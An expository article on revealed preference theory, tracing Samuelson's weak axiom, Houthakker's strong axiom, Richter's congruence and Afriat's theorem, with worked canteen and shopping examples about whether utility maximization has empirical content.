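# Revealed Preference Theory and the Charge That Utility Maximization Is Vacuous

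## What utility maximization claims and why it is accused of saying nothing

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics that works out what people's choices imply about their preferences, and which choices no consistent preferences could produce. The American economist Paul Samuelson began it in 1938. It grew out of the most common explanation in economics, that people do what they do because it maximizes their utility. Roughly, this means that they take the option they rank highest among those open to them. Critics have long objected that an ingenious enough economist can find a utility function to fit any behavior, which would make the explanation empty. Revealed preference theory is the main attempt to answer them, by stating exactly which observations utility maximization rules out. A version of this dispute now concerns whether theorems about rational choice constrain how AI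 systems behave.

### Rankings, menus and numbers

Suppose Maria eats every day at a canteen that sells soup, salad and pasta. A preference ranking orders the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. Economists normally require it to be complete (Maria can compare any two dishes) and transitive (if soup ranks above salad and salad above pasta, then soup ranks above pasta). A menu is the set of options she can choose from, which in the canteen depends on what the kitchen has run out of. A shopper's menu is every bundle of goods she can afford at given prices and income. A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for options that rank higher, such as 3 for soup, 2 for salad and 1 for pasta. Maria maximizes utility if she chooses a dish with the highest number on the day's menu.

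An observer sees only the choices and has to work back from them to a ranking. Rationalizing the choices means finding a ranking or utility function under which every observed choice was a best available option. If Maria takes soup whenever there is soup, and salad when there is only salad and pasta, her choices are rationalized by ranking soup first, salad second and pasta third. If she takes soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup, no ranking without ties can rationalize her choices.

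Four of the canteen's menus leave Maria a choice, namely the three pairs of dishes and the full set of three. Her choices from them can form 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 patterns. Each of the six possible rankings without ties produces exactly one pattern, so the hypothesis rules out the other 18. Those 18 patterns are its empirical content, the set of possible observations that a theory excludes. This count depends on several assumptions, including that there are no ties. If all three dishes may tie, every choice is a best available one, and all 24 patterns are consistent with the hypothesis.

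The numbers 3, 2 and 1 carry no information beyond the order, and economists call utility in this sense ordinal. Earlier economists such as Alfred Marshall had thought that utility could be measured given enough facts. Hicks and Allen (1934), in *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, credited the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto with showing that it could not, because a utility function determines a scale of preferences but many different functions fit the same scale. One may number successive positions on the scale 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and both series fit people's actual behavior equally well. So there is no fact about whether Maria likes soup three times as much as pasta.

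Gambles change this, because two sets of utilities that rank the dishes identically can predict different choices. Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and a person who maximizes it ranks gambles as well as sure things. Suppose Maria can choose either salad for certain or a coin toss between soup and pasta. If salad has a utility of 2 and the other two dishes have utilities of 3 and 1, the toss is worth 2 and she is indifferent. If the numbers are squared to 4, 9 and 1, the toss is worth 5 and salad only 4, so she gambles. Only the unit and zero point of the scale remain arbitrary (U can be replaced by aU + b, where a > 0), and economists call this kind of utility cardinal.

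In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the standard source, von Neumann and Morgenstern sought an exact description of how individuals try to maximize utility. Expected utility requires more of people than that they rank their options. Among other things, their preferences must satisfy independence. If Maria prefers soup to salad, she must also prefer a gamble with a half chance of soup to one with a half chance of salad when the other half of both gambles is the same.

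### The circle

Suppose Maria takes the soup, and we explain her choice by saying that the soup had the most utility for her. If the only evidence for this is that she took the soup, the explanation just repeats that she took it. Naked Capitalism's *Joan Robinson’s “Introduction to Modern Economics”* (2014) quotes a textbook definition in which the economist Joan Robinson showed this circularity: utility is whatever it is about goods that "makes individuals want to buy them", and people buy goods for the utility they will get from them. Robinson regarded the concept as metaphysics.

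Samuelson had made much the same complaint in the journal *Economica* in 1938. Once economists stopped believing in utility as a psychological quantity, he wrote, it lost its only possible virtue as an explanation of behavior "in other than a circular sense". If anyone had managed to measure satisfaction, the measurement would have been evidence independent of the choice. Economists gave up that idea partly to base the theory more firmly on observation, but doing so made the theory more circular. In *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands traces consumer theory from measured pleasure to ordinal rankings to revealed preference, and finds the same motive behind each change. He also finds that economists never agreed on the empirical content of any of these versions.

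If a preference is simply a pattern in choices, then explaining a choice by a preference is completely circular. Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that, on this view, "I chose the vegetarian dish because I preferred it" amounts to "I chose it because I chose it", and an event cannot cause itself.

Prediction makes the theory somewhat less circular, and it does not require knowing what anyone is thinking. Beck notes that economists today estimate a utility function from some choices and use it to predict others. If Maria chose soup over salad on Monday and salad over pasta on Tuesday, the prediction is that she will choose soup on Wednesday, when only soup and pasta are left. That prediction can fail. It is less clear whether a correct prediction also explains her choice. Beck's objection still applies here, since a summary of earlier choices is not obviously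 a cause of the next one.

### Three different charges

People who call utility maximization vacuous may mean any of the following, and they often slide from one to another:

1. The hypothesis is true by definition.
2. The hypothesis may be false, but no observation could show that it is.
3. Some observation could refute the hypothesis, but it implies too little to explain anything.

At most one of these claims can be right. A statement that is true by definition cannot be false, and a hypothesis cannot be both refutable and irrefutable by observation.

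Whether the hypothesis is true by definition depends on how "utility" is defined. If it means whatever the chosen option had most of, then people maximize utility by definition, just as triangles have three sides. Some economists have been content with certainty that needs no test. Murray Rothbard's essay *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics* defends praxeology, a school that deduces economics from axioms about human action. Rothbard held that these axioms are true and meaningful from the start, whereas those of physics acquire meaning only by explaining and predicting facts.

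The claim that Maria used a single ranking to choose from all four menus is different, because she might not be maximizing anything. Hodgson (2012), a severe critic of the theory, concedes this in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*. He also faults other writers, including the economist Herbert Simon, for confusing statements that nobody can refute with statements that are true by definition.

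For the charge that no observation could count against the hypothesis, critics can quote Samuelson himself. In 1937, a year before he began revealed preference theory, he wrote that "all types of observable behaviour might conceivably result from such an assumption". Hodgson takes the remark as a verdict on utility maximization in general. The assumption that Samuelson had in front of him was narrower. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, reconstructs the 1937 paper, in which Samuelson tried to measure utility from the way a person spreads spending over time. He assumed that the person maximizes the total

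J = ∫₀ᵇ U(x) e^(−πt) dt

where x is the rate of spending at time t, U(x) is the utility of spending at that rate, b is the end of the period and π is the rate at which the person discounts future utility. Samuelson treated the adding-up of utilities across dates as an axiom, which in his usage meant that experience could not refute it.

Fievet has good reason to think this position would be hard to sustain today. Adding up the utilities of separate dates implies that what Maria consumes at one time doesn't affect how she values what she consumes at another. If she enjoys a first course more when she knows that a second is coming, the formula is wrong about her, and an experimenter could find that out. The constant discount rate rules out still more. In Fievet's example, someone who is indifferent between 1,000 euros today and 1,100 in a year must also be indifferent between 1,000 euros in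 five years and 1,100 in six. So Samuelson's remark looks mistaken even about the assumption that prompted it, at least if the experimenter may suppose that tastes don't change between observations.

Later in the same paper, Samuelson called the assumption "completely arbitrary". The historian Roger Backhouse finds no trace in Samuelson's 1937 publications of the idea that economists should look for statements that evidence could in principle refute. The idea appears in Samuelson's papers of the following winter, including the *Economica* article. The irrefutability claim persisted after he changed his mind, and the economist Lawrence Boland later defended it on purely logical grounds.

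The remaining complaint is that the hypothesis implies too little, which Hodgson (2003) illustrates with voting. Some early models of elections assumed that voters weigh the cost of voting against the benefit, which is minute when millions of others vote too. These models predicted that nobody would vote, but large numbers of people do. Political theorists then added some utility from the act of voting itself, and the models came closer to real turnout. Both versions assumed utility maximization, so Hodgson concludes that the predictions come from the additional assumptions. He cites the economist Mark Blaug, who called the rationality hypothesis by itself "rather weak".

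This goes a little too far, because a cost of voting and a tiny benefit imply nothing about turnout until someone adds that voters compare the two and take the better option. Still, utility maximization alone is equally compatible with full and empty polling stations, so the credit for the prediction belongs to the assumptions about cost and benefit.

How damaging that is depends on what one wants from an explanation. Hodgson wants a causal mechanism. He remarks that we learn nothing about chickens or roads from being told that the chicken crossed the road to maximize its utility, and that a theory that aliens have programmed us all would be just as general. Samuelson (1970), in his Nobel lecture, viewed generality more favorably. He interpreted the physicist Ernst Mach as holding that a good explanation is simple, easy to remember and able to fit many different observable facts, and he valued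 maximum principles on those grounds. Wide application is a merit by Mach's standard, but it stops being one if the theory would have fit any other possible observations too.

### Payoffs and utility

Much of the disagreement over whether experiments have refuted "rationality" arises because the word refers to two hypotheses, payoff maximization and utility maximization. Hodgson's most useful contribution is to separate them. He defines a payoff as an explicit reward, usually money, whose expected value the players and the analyst all know. Payoff maximizers try to get as much of it as they can, assuming the other players are doing the same. Utility can depend on anything, including fairness, custom or the pleasure of seeing someone else win.

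In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money with another, who can accept the division or reject it and leave both with nothing. A responder who maximizes their own payoff accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who does the same offers as little as possible. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran the game in a range of cultures and found that players rarely reach this outcome and that the pattern of play varies between cultures. Rejections are the clearest evidence that players are not just maximizing their payoffs, because a generous offer might only reflect a fear of rejection, whereas a player who rejects an offer gives up money for certain.

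None of this counts against the hypothesis that the players maximize utility, because a player may care about fairness as well as money. The same defense is available for choices between gambles. When people are offered $10 for certain or a 2 percent chance of $1,000, some take the $10, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. They are not maximizing expected money, but they may well be maximizing expected utility. If the utility of a sum is its square root, for instance, the $10 has a utility of about 3.2 and the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.6.

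Hodgson concludes that experiments have refuted payoff maximization but cannot refute utility maximization. The first claim is fairly secure for people in general, though some economists, including Ken Binmore, still expect players to approximately maximize payoffs when the stakes are large and they have time to learn. Experiments can also be designed to link the two hypotheses. The experimental economist Vernon Smith proposed rules, such as large and obvious rewards and limits on communication, to make money outweigh whatever else the subjects cared about. A result against payoff maximization would then count against utility maximization too. But Smith admitted that the rules cannot guarantee that money outweighs everything else, since nobody observes preferences directly.

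The real disagreement is over the second half of the verdict. Herbert Gintis, an economist who gave up payoff maximization, defends utility maximization as a claim about consistency, which inconsistent behavior would seem to refute. Maria's circle of choices is the obvious example of such behavior, since she chooses soup over salad, salad over pasta and pasta over soup. Hodgson replies that no two choices take place in identical circumstances, so a defender of the hypothesis can always find some difference between the lunches and use it to explain the circle.

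The circle therefore refutes utility maximization only when combined with four restrictions: Friday's soup counts as the same option as Monday's, Maria's tastes did not change during the week, she had correct beliefs about what was in each dish, and the permitted utility functions exclude any that rank all three dishes equally. If we drop any one of these restrictions entirely, some utility function will fit her choices.

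## Samuelson's and Houthakker's axioms: choice data in place of utility

In his 1938 *Economica* paper, Samuelson described the history of demand theory as a series of assumptions thrown away. Economists had first given up the idea that the utility of one good is independent of how much a person has of another, and then the idea that utility is measurable. They still used the indifference curve, a line joining bundles that a consumer likes equally well, but Samuelson thought it open to the same objection. Economists assumed that the more bread people have, the less of other goods they will give up for another loaf. Many would deny that introspection can establish this, he argued. The only other reason to believe it was that it led to plausible demand in the market, so one might as well start with the demand.

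So Samuelson proposed to "start anew in direct attack upon the problem" (quoted in Bossert and Suzumura, *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, 2009). He started with a demand function, a rule that gives the bundle a consumer buys at any given prices and income. He placed one restriction on it to see how much of the existing theory followed.

In *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947), Samuelson applied a similar standard to economics as a whole. He wanted "meaningful theorems", meaning hypotheses about data that someone could conceivably refute, if only under ideal conditions. For consumer theory, he wanted conditions that a finite number of observations could refute. This was demanding for a theory written in calculus, because nobody observes an infinitely small change in price.

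### The weak axiom

Suppose Maria buys only bread and apples. One week a loaf costs €1 and an apple €2, and she buys 2 loaves and 4 apples for €10. The next week the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 loaves and 2 apples, again for €10. Each week, the other week's bundle would have cost her only €8, so each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, which violates the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP).

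Write p·x for the cost of bundle x at prices p. Suppose she buys x⁰ at prices p⁰ and a different bundle x¹ at prices p¹. As Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, states it, WARP requires that

if p⁰·x¹ ≤ p⁰·x⁰, then p¹·x⁰ > p¹·x¹.

If a consumer buys one bundle when she could have afforded a second, then the first must be too expensive for her when she buys the second. Samuelson expected this axiom to "gain ready acquiescence".

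The axiom looks modest, but it implies a law about prices. Suppose the price of apples rises, and someone raises Maria's income by just enough that she can still buy her old bundle. Economists call what she buys then her compensated demand. The extra income matters because a price rise also makes her poorer, which could push her purchases of apples either way. If she always spends her whole income, the argument runs as follows:

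1. Her new bundle x¹ costs the same at the new prices as her old bundle x⁰, so p¹·x¹ = p¹·x⁰.
2. If the bundles differ, she bought x¹ when she could have had x⁰, so x¹ is revealed preferred to x⁰.
3. By WARP, she could not have afforded x¹ at the old prices, so p⁰·x¹ > p⁰·x⁰.
4. Subtracting the third line from the first gives (p¹ − p⁰)·(x¹ − x⁰) < 0.

Only the price of apples has changed, so the left-hand side is the change in that price multiplied by the change in the number of apples. The price went up, so the number went down if the bundles differ and stayed the same if they do not. Compensated demand for a good therefore does not rise with its price.

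An experimenter could check this with two shopping trips. Say Maria buys 5 apples at €1 each, the price goes to €2, and she gets €5 more to spend. If she now comes home with 6 apples, her new bundle would have cost €1 less than her old one at the old prices, and she has violated WARP. (This assumes, as before, that her tastes have not changed between trips.)

### A circle that WARP lets through

Samuelson derived almost all of the accepted theory of demand from WARP, but he could not derive one implication of utility maximization. For very small compensated price changes, a one-cent rise in the price of tea must change purchases of coffee by as much as a one-cent rise in the price of coffee changes purchases of tea. WARP does not guarantee this symmetry when there are more than two goods. Samuelson suspected that this failure involved chains of three or more choices.

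For example, suppose a consumer choosing among three goods makes three purchases, each time buying one unit of a single good and spending 2.

| Purchase | Price of good 1 | Price of good 2 | Price of good 3 | Bought | Affordable but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | Good 1 | Good 2 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 | Good 3 | Good 1 |

No two of these purchases violate WARP. Purchase A reveals a preference for good 1 over good 2, and purchase B does not contradict it, because good 1 then cost 3, which the consumer could not afford. The same is true of the other two pairs. Yet the three purchases together rank good 1 above good 2, good 2 above good 3, and good 3 above good 1, so no ranking without ties can rationalize them. Allowing ties doesn't help either if the consumer would always like a little more of something, because buying the rejected good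 would have left 1 to spend each time.

With only two goods this cannot happen, as Hugh Rose proved in 1958. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, explain why by identifying which prices allow choices to form a circle without violating WARP. They divide each list of prices by the amount the consumer spent, so that every purchase costs 1. WARP is enough to rule out circles if, for any three of the resulting lists, some weighted average of two is at least as high as the third for every good, or at most as high for every good.

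To see how this stops a circle, suppose x¹ is revealed preferred to x², x² to x³ and x³ to x¹, and that no price in the first list is higher than in some average of the other two lists. The consumer could afford x³ at the second prices and bought it at the third, so x³ is affordable at any average of the two, and therefore at the first prices. That makes x¹ revealed preferred to x³ as well as x³ to x¹, which violates WARP. A similar argument covers the case where no price in the first list is lower than in the average, and Cherchye and colleagues extend the result to longer circles.

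The condition always holds with two goods. If the three lists are ordered by the price of good 1, some weighted average of the outer two matches the middle list on that price. This average can differ from the middle list only in the price of good 2, so it is either at least as high for both goods or at most as high for both. With three goods the condition can fail, because every average of two lists may be higher than the remaining list for one good and lower for another. In the table, any average of the first two lists has a higher price for good 1 than the third list and a lower price for good 2.

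Hundreds of goods can be treated as two if they fall into two groups and relative prices within each group never change. Cherchye and colleagues point out that real prices seldom meet this condition.

### What Houthakker proved

In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker closed the gap by extending WARP to chains of any length. He called his condition semi-transitivity, and Samuelson restated it as the strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP). Under SARP, if x⁰ is revealed preferred to x¹, x¹ to x², and so on to xⁿ, and the bundles are not all the same, then xⁿ must not be revealed preferred to x⁰. The three purchases in the table violate SARP.

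Houthakker proved that, under some technical conditions, a demand function satisfies SARP if and only if it comes from maximizing a utility function. It is easy to show that utility maximization implies SARP. If a consumer has a single best bundle in every budget, each step of a chain leads to a bundle with less utility, so the chain can never return to its start. Isaac, in lecture notes that follow the economist Robert Pollak, considers Houthakker's achievement to be proving the converse, that the absence of circles guarantees a utility function.

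This gives an exact answer to the charge of vacuity, at least for demand functions. Utility maximization rules out every demand function that contains a circle, and no others. The hypothesis also meets Samuelson's standard of refutability, since any circle consists of a finite number of purchases.

It comes with conditions, some of which Samuelson acknowledged in a footnote in 1950. He had assumed that a consumer who buys one bundle is never indifferent between it and another affordable one, and that nobody has so much of everything that more would be useless. He said he had dodged such problems by "taking refuge in over-strong assumptions". Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, note that Samuelson and Houthakker also both supposed that the observer knows the whole demand function, that is, what the consumer would buy at every possible combination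 of prices and income. In practice, an economist who has only a finite set of observed purchases needs a different theorem, which Sydney Afriat supplied in 1967.

### Menus without prices

The idea of revealed preference does not require prices. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow proposed applying WARP to choices from every finite menu. For someone who chooses one option from each menu, the axiom requires that if she chooses x when y is available, she never chooses y when x is available.

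This makes chains unnecessary. Maria's circle of lunches (soup over salad, salad over pasta, pasta over soup) satisfies WARP as long as she faces only pairs of dishes. If she is also offered all three, any choice violates WARP, because soup contradicts her choice of pasta over soup, salad contradicts her choice of soup over salad, and pasta contradicts her choice of salad over pasta. On the canteen's four menus, WARP by itself therefore rules out the same 18 patterns that a ranking without ties rules out. Amartya Sen showed in 1971 that menus of two and three options are enough for the general result. The consumer in the table did not violate WARP because she never had a budget that put all three goods within reach.

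Arrow extended WARP beyond budgets because it seems plausible when we think about choosing between two things, for reasons unrelated to the shape of a budget. Sen added that anyone who treats WARP as an axiom has no reason to restrict it to budgets. Sen's point is fair if the axiom is a standard of reasonable choice, for instance in judging voting procedures, which was one of Arrow's interests. But the extension is little use for testing shoppers' behavior. Border observes that market data only include choices from budgets, and only finitely many of them, so they can't supply what a theorem requires if it relies on choices from every pair and triple.

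In *Revealed Preference Theory*, Richter (1966) removed this requirement by allowing any collection of menus. To represent ties, he also allowed a person to choose several options from one menu. Under his condition, congruence, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from x to y and the person chooses y from a menu that also contains x, she must choose x too. Border sets out the proof that congruence is equivalent to having a complete and transitive ranking. The chains rank some of the options, and Edward Szpilrajn's 1930 theorem guarantees that one can rank the rest without reversing any strict preference. When a person chooses exactly one option from each menu, congruence and SARP are equivalent.

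Richter's treatment of ties blocks the easiest way to rationalize everything, which is to declare Maria indifferent between all the dishes. In his framework an indifferent Maria would choose all three, so a record showing only soup counts against indifference. But real records nearly always show one dish. Border suggests that in a laboratory one could ask people to strike out the options they reject, but purchases and ballots don't give us that information. If someone eats a burrito on Monday, pasta on Tuesday and sushi on Wednesday, we could record this as three choices that reveal indifference or as one choice of a varied week.

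Not every ranking can be represented by a utility function. Border adapts an example of Richter's in which a consumer wants the largest total quantity of two goods and, between equal totals, prefers more of the second. Her demand satisfies SARP, but no utility function can generate it. For every possible total, the utility of having it all in the second good would have to exceed the utility of having it all in the first, and the intervals between these utilities could not overlap for different totals. There are uncountably many totals, but the number line can contain only countably many such non-overlapping intervals. Her behavior is still consistent, but the example explains why theorems about utility functions need extra technical conditions.

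### Did utility come back?

In 1938 Samuelson had wanted a theory "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". Houthakker's theorem left him with one that was equivalent to utility theory. Bossert and Suzumura write that, given Samuelson's declared purpose, one may regard this as "a pathetic collapse", though they add that people should have expected it. There had been a hint much earlier, when Pareto, according to the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, showed how to go from indifference curves to market behavior and back.

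Samuelson had meanwhile begun to describe his program as supporting utility theory rather than getting rid of utility. Isaac reports that by the *Foundations* Samuelson allowed that the two approaches could be complementary. In 1948 he wrote that what people do in the market reveals their "preference pattern", provided that they have a consistent one. This makes choices evidence of preferences, which the earlier program had tried to do without. In 1950 he recalled that WARP had taken him most of the way towards "new foundations for utility theory".

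Historians disagree about whether Samuelson changed his mind. Wong, in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory*, disputes that Samuelson's contributions are consistent with one another. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, reads the 1938 paper as Samuelson's attempt at a purely behaviorist theory, motivated by his view that the move to ordinal utility had not gone far enough. Hands (2014), in *Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory*, draws on Samuelson's archives and calls the question "Das Paul Samuelson Problem". He treats revealed preference as a broad framework containing several sharply different theories. If he is right, it is a mistake to look for a single purpose behind all of them.

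Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, rejects the view that the young Samuelson was a behaviorist. He argues that Samuelson tried out conflicting approaches in 1936 and 1937 but had settled on ordinal utility by about mid-1938, so there was no conversion between 1938 and 1950 to explain. This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the *Economica* paper, unless Samuelson changed his mind within months of publishing it in February 1938.

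The failure to replace utility matters less for the charge of vacuity than it did for Samuelson's original ambition. Because SARP is equivalent to utility maximization, a circle of purchases counts as evidence against utility maximization itself, given the theorem's assumptions about ties, tastes and spending. A weaker axiom would have left out some of what utility maximization forbids, and a violation of a stronger one might not have counted against utility maximization at all.

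## Afriat's theorem and how a dataset is tested

Houthakker's theorem applies to a complete demand function, but a survey of household spending contains only a finite list of purchases. One way around this is to assume a formula for demand and fit it to the list. But if the formula fits badly, it may be wrong rather than the hypothesis that the household maximizes utility.

Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, approached the problem without such a formula. The paper, published in a journal in 1967, led to a theorem that gives a condition for a finite list of prices and purchases to be consistent with at least one sensible utility function. A computer can check this condition.

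### Allowing for ties

Suppose loaves and apples both cost €1, and Maria buys ten loaves one week and ten apples the next. Each bundle is revealed preferred to the other, so she violates SARP. But she may like a loaf exactly as much as an apple. Both purchases would then maximize her utility, so a fair test has to allow for indifference.

Utility maximization can't be tested from purchases alone if the consumer may be indifferent between everything, because any purchase would then be a best one. Richter dealt with this by recording every option that a person finds acceptable. Spending data contain only one bundle per budget, so the modern form of Afriat's theorem relies instead on local non-satiation, the assumption that arbitrarily close to every bundle is another that the consumer likes better. Someone who always enjoys a little more bread meets this condition.

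Local non-satiation means that every bundle has a better one very close to it. Suppose Maria buys bundle x when bundle y costs strictly less. Some bundle very close to y is better than y and still within her budget. She chose x when she could have bought that bundle, so x is at least as good as it and therefore strictly better than y. If y costs exactly as much as x, she may be indifferent between them.

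The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) therefore forbids a circle of revealed preferences only if it contains a step in which the rejected bundle was strictly cheaper. In symbols, if a chain of revealed preferences leads from xᵗ to xˢ, GARP requires that

pˢ·xˢ ≤ pˢ·xᵗ.

In other words, xᵗ must not have been cheaper than xˢ when Maria bought xˢ. A maximizer with locally non-satiated preferences always satisfies this condition, because a cycle of revealed preferences with a strict step would make some bundle worse than itself. Maria's choices of ten loaves and ten apples pass, because when she bought either one, the other cost exactly the same.

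### The theorem

Afriat's theorem, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state it, is that the following four conditions are equivalent for any finite list of purchases:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference ranking rationalizes the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
3. There is a number uᵗ and a positive number λᵗ for each purchase t, such that uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗpᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) for every pair of purchases s and t. These are the Afriat inequalities.
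4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalizes the purchases.

A continuous function has no jumps. A strictly increasing one gives a higher number to any bundle with more of one good and no less of the others. With a concave one, the utility of a mixture of two bundles, such as half of each, is at least the corresponding average of their utilities.

Surprisingly, any finite list of choices without a forbidden circle is consistent with some well-behaved utility function. Fostel, Scarf and Todd (2003), in *Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem*, say the hard step is deriving the Afriat inequalities from GARP. Afriat's original proof of this step is correct only if no bundle costs exactly what the consumer spent on another one, so it doesn't cover the ties that GARP was supposed to allow.

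Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Hal Varian in 1982 gave proofs that cover ties. Diewert also related the inequalities to linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. Afriat had called his condition cyclical consistency, and the name GARP comes from Varian's 1982 paper. *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* set out how to test data, recover preferences and forecast demand without assuming a formula for utility or demand.

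### Running the test

The test has four steps:

1. Work out what every bundle would have cost at the prices of every purchase.
2. For each purchase, mark the bundles that cost no more than the one the consumer bought. The bundle she bought is directly revealed preferred to these.
3. Join the marks into chains. If the first bundle leads to the second and the second to the third, mark the first as revealed preferred to the third, and continue until there is nothing to add.
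4. Look for two bundles such that a chain leads from the first to the second, but the first was strictly cheaper when the consumer bought the second. The data violate GARP if there is such a pair and satisfy it if there is none.

Suppose Maria has €10 to spend on each of two shopping trips. On the first trip, a loaf costs €2 and an apple €1. On the second, the prices are swapped. The table compares two possible pairs of purchases. Each bundle lists loaves first, then apples.

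| Dataset | Bought at prices (2, 1) | Cost of that bundle at (1, 2) | Bought at prices (1, 2) | Cost of that bundle at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2.5, 5) | 12.5 | (5, 2.5) | 12.5 |
| Second | (4, 2) | 8 | (2, 4) | 8 |

In the first dataset, neither bundle was within Maria's budget when she bought the other, so there is nothing to mark. No circle can arise, and the data pass. The second dataset consists of the purchases that violated WARP in the previous section. Each bundle is strictly revealed preferred to the other, so the data fail.

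Testing two purchases doesn't require chains, but testing the three purchases that satisfied WARP in the previous section does. The consumer bought good 1 over good 2, then good 2 over good 3, and finally good 3 when good 1 was cheaper. Step 3 links good 1 to good 3, and step 4 then shows that good 1 cost 1 when the consumer spent 2 on good 3.

Chains also make the test practical. Fostel and colleagues note that the number of possible circles grows exponentially with the number of purchases. With 50 purchases, about 6 × 10⁶² circles pass through all of them, far too many to check one at a time. Varian's method joins chains with a standard algorithm, and the number of operations grows only with the cube of the number of purchases. For 50 purchases, that is on the order of 125,000 operations, which a computer can do easily.

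The result is either pass or fail, so a rejected bundle that was one cent cheaper counts as much as one that was €2 cheaper. Economists therefore often supplement it with the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which measures how far the data are from passing.

### Building a utility function from the purchases

The Afriat inequalities are a second way of running the test, and their solution also gives a utility function. Demuynck and Hjertstrand interpret uᵗ as the utility of the bundle in purchase t and λᵗ as the utility of an extra euro at that point. If another bundle would have cost €2.50 more than Maria spent, its utility can exceed that of her own bundle by at most 2.5λᵗ. This limit holds because the utility function is concave, so extra spending never adds utility faster than it did at the start.

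In the first dataset each bundle would have cost €2.50 too much on the other trip, so the inequalities are

u² ≤ u¹ + 2.5λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² + 2.5λ².

One solution is to set both utilities to 10 and both λs to 1. Each purchase then supplies an upper limit on the utility of any bundle x, namely uᵗ + λᵗpᵗ·(x − xᵗ), and Afriat's construction takes the lowest of these limits. For a loaves and b apples, the limits are 10 + (2a + b − 10) and 10 + (a + 2b − 10), so the utility function is

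U(a, b) = min{2a + b, a + 2b}.

This function rationalizes both purchases. On the first trip, a bundle costs 2a + b, so no affordable bundle has a utility above 10. The bundle (2.5, 5) reaches 10, since its two limits are 10 and 12.5. The same reasoning applies to the second trip, with the goods exchanged.

In the second dataset each bundle would have cost €2 less than Maria spent on the other trip. The inequalities become

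u² ≤ u¹ − 2λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 2λ².

The circle of preferences appears in the algebra as a contradiction. Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Functions that rank the two bundles differently can fit the first dataset equally well. For example, min{2a + b, a + 2b + 1} fits it and gives the second bundle a utility of 11 and the first a utility of 10. Moving the 1 to the other limit reverses the ranking. Fostel and colleagues prove that if no bundle was affordable at the prices of any other purchase, a suitable utility function exists for every possible ranking of the bundles. Maria's purchases in the first dataset are therefore consistent with maximization but don't show which bundle she prefers. The test also had little power here, where power is the probability of rejecting behavior that does not come from maximization.

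### Which assumptions have testable consequences

Without local non-satiation, the theorem has no content. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that a constant utility function rationalizes every dataset. If every bundle has a utility of 0, then every affordable bundle is a best one, including both of Maria's purchases in the second dataset.

*A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior* (Reny 2014) describes a less obvious trick, which assigns a utility of 1 to every bundle the consumer has ever bought and 0 to all others. This function is not constant, and it seems to express a definite taste for the bundles she bought. But it too fits every dataset, because we wrote it after looking at the purchases. Local non-satiation excludes both this function and the constant one, since neither ranks any bundle above those she bought.

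For shoppers this is a mild assumption. If we rejected it to defend the purchases in the second dataset, we would have to suppose, among other things, that Maria gets nothing from an extra loaf. On the first trip she could have bought (2, 4) and used the €2 left over to add a loaf, but she chose (4, 2). So if (3, 4) is better than (2, 4), then (4, 2) is also better than (2, 4). The same argument with an extra apple on the second trip gives the opposite ranking.

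No finite list of purchases can refute continuity or concavity on its own. If any locally non-satiated ranking rationalizes the data, so does a continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function. Assuming concavity therefore excludes no data that GARP allows. This is odd, because economists often treat concavity as a real claim about tastes, since it implies that people like mixtures.

Polisson and Renou (2016), in *Afriat’s Theorem and Samuelson’s ‘Eternal Darkness’*, explain this by noting that utility is ordinal. In one of their examples, a consumer buys (4, 1) at prices (1, 2), (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), and (2, 1) at prices (2, 1), and ranks the bundles in that order. Suppose we assign the bundles utilities of 3, 1 and 0. The bundle halfway between the best and the worst is (3, 1), which cost 8 at the second prices, the same as (2, 2). A concave function would have to give (3,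 1) a utility of at least 1.5, so (2, 2), with a utility of 1, would not have been a best choice.

But we chose those numbers ourselves. Utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 0 preserve the ranking, and the halfway bundle now needs a utility of only 3/8. Polisson and Renou prove that for a finite dataset we can always shrink the gaps near the top of the ranking enough for a concave function to fit.

Whether concavity can be tested also depends on the shape of the budget. Someone who dislikes mixtures has indifference curves that bow away from the origin. At fixed prices, such a person never chooses a point on the bend, because some affordable bundle to one side of it is better. Samuelson in 1950 called such points "shrouded in eternal darkness". Concavity can have testable consequences of its own if each extra unit costs more than the last, as under some electricity tariffs, which makes the edge of the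 budget bulge outward. It still adds nothing to GARP if each extra unit costs less than the last.

Some other technical-looking assumptions can fail even at fixed prices. If a consumer buys the same bundle, with some of each good, at two different sets of relative prices, the data can satisfy both GARP and SARP. But Dziewulski and colleagues show that no smooth (differentiable) utility function can rationalize the data, because the indifference curve through that bundle must have a kink.

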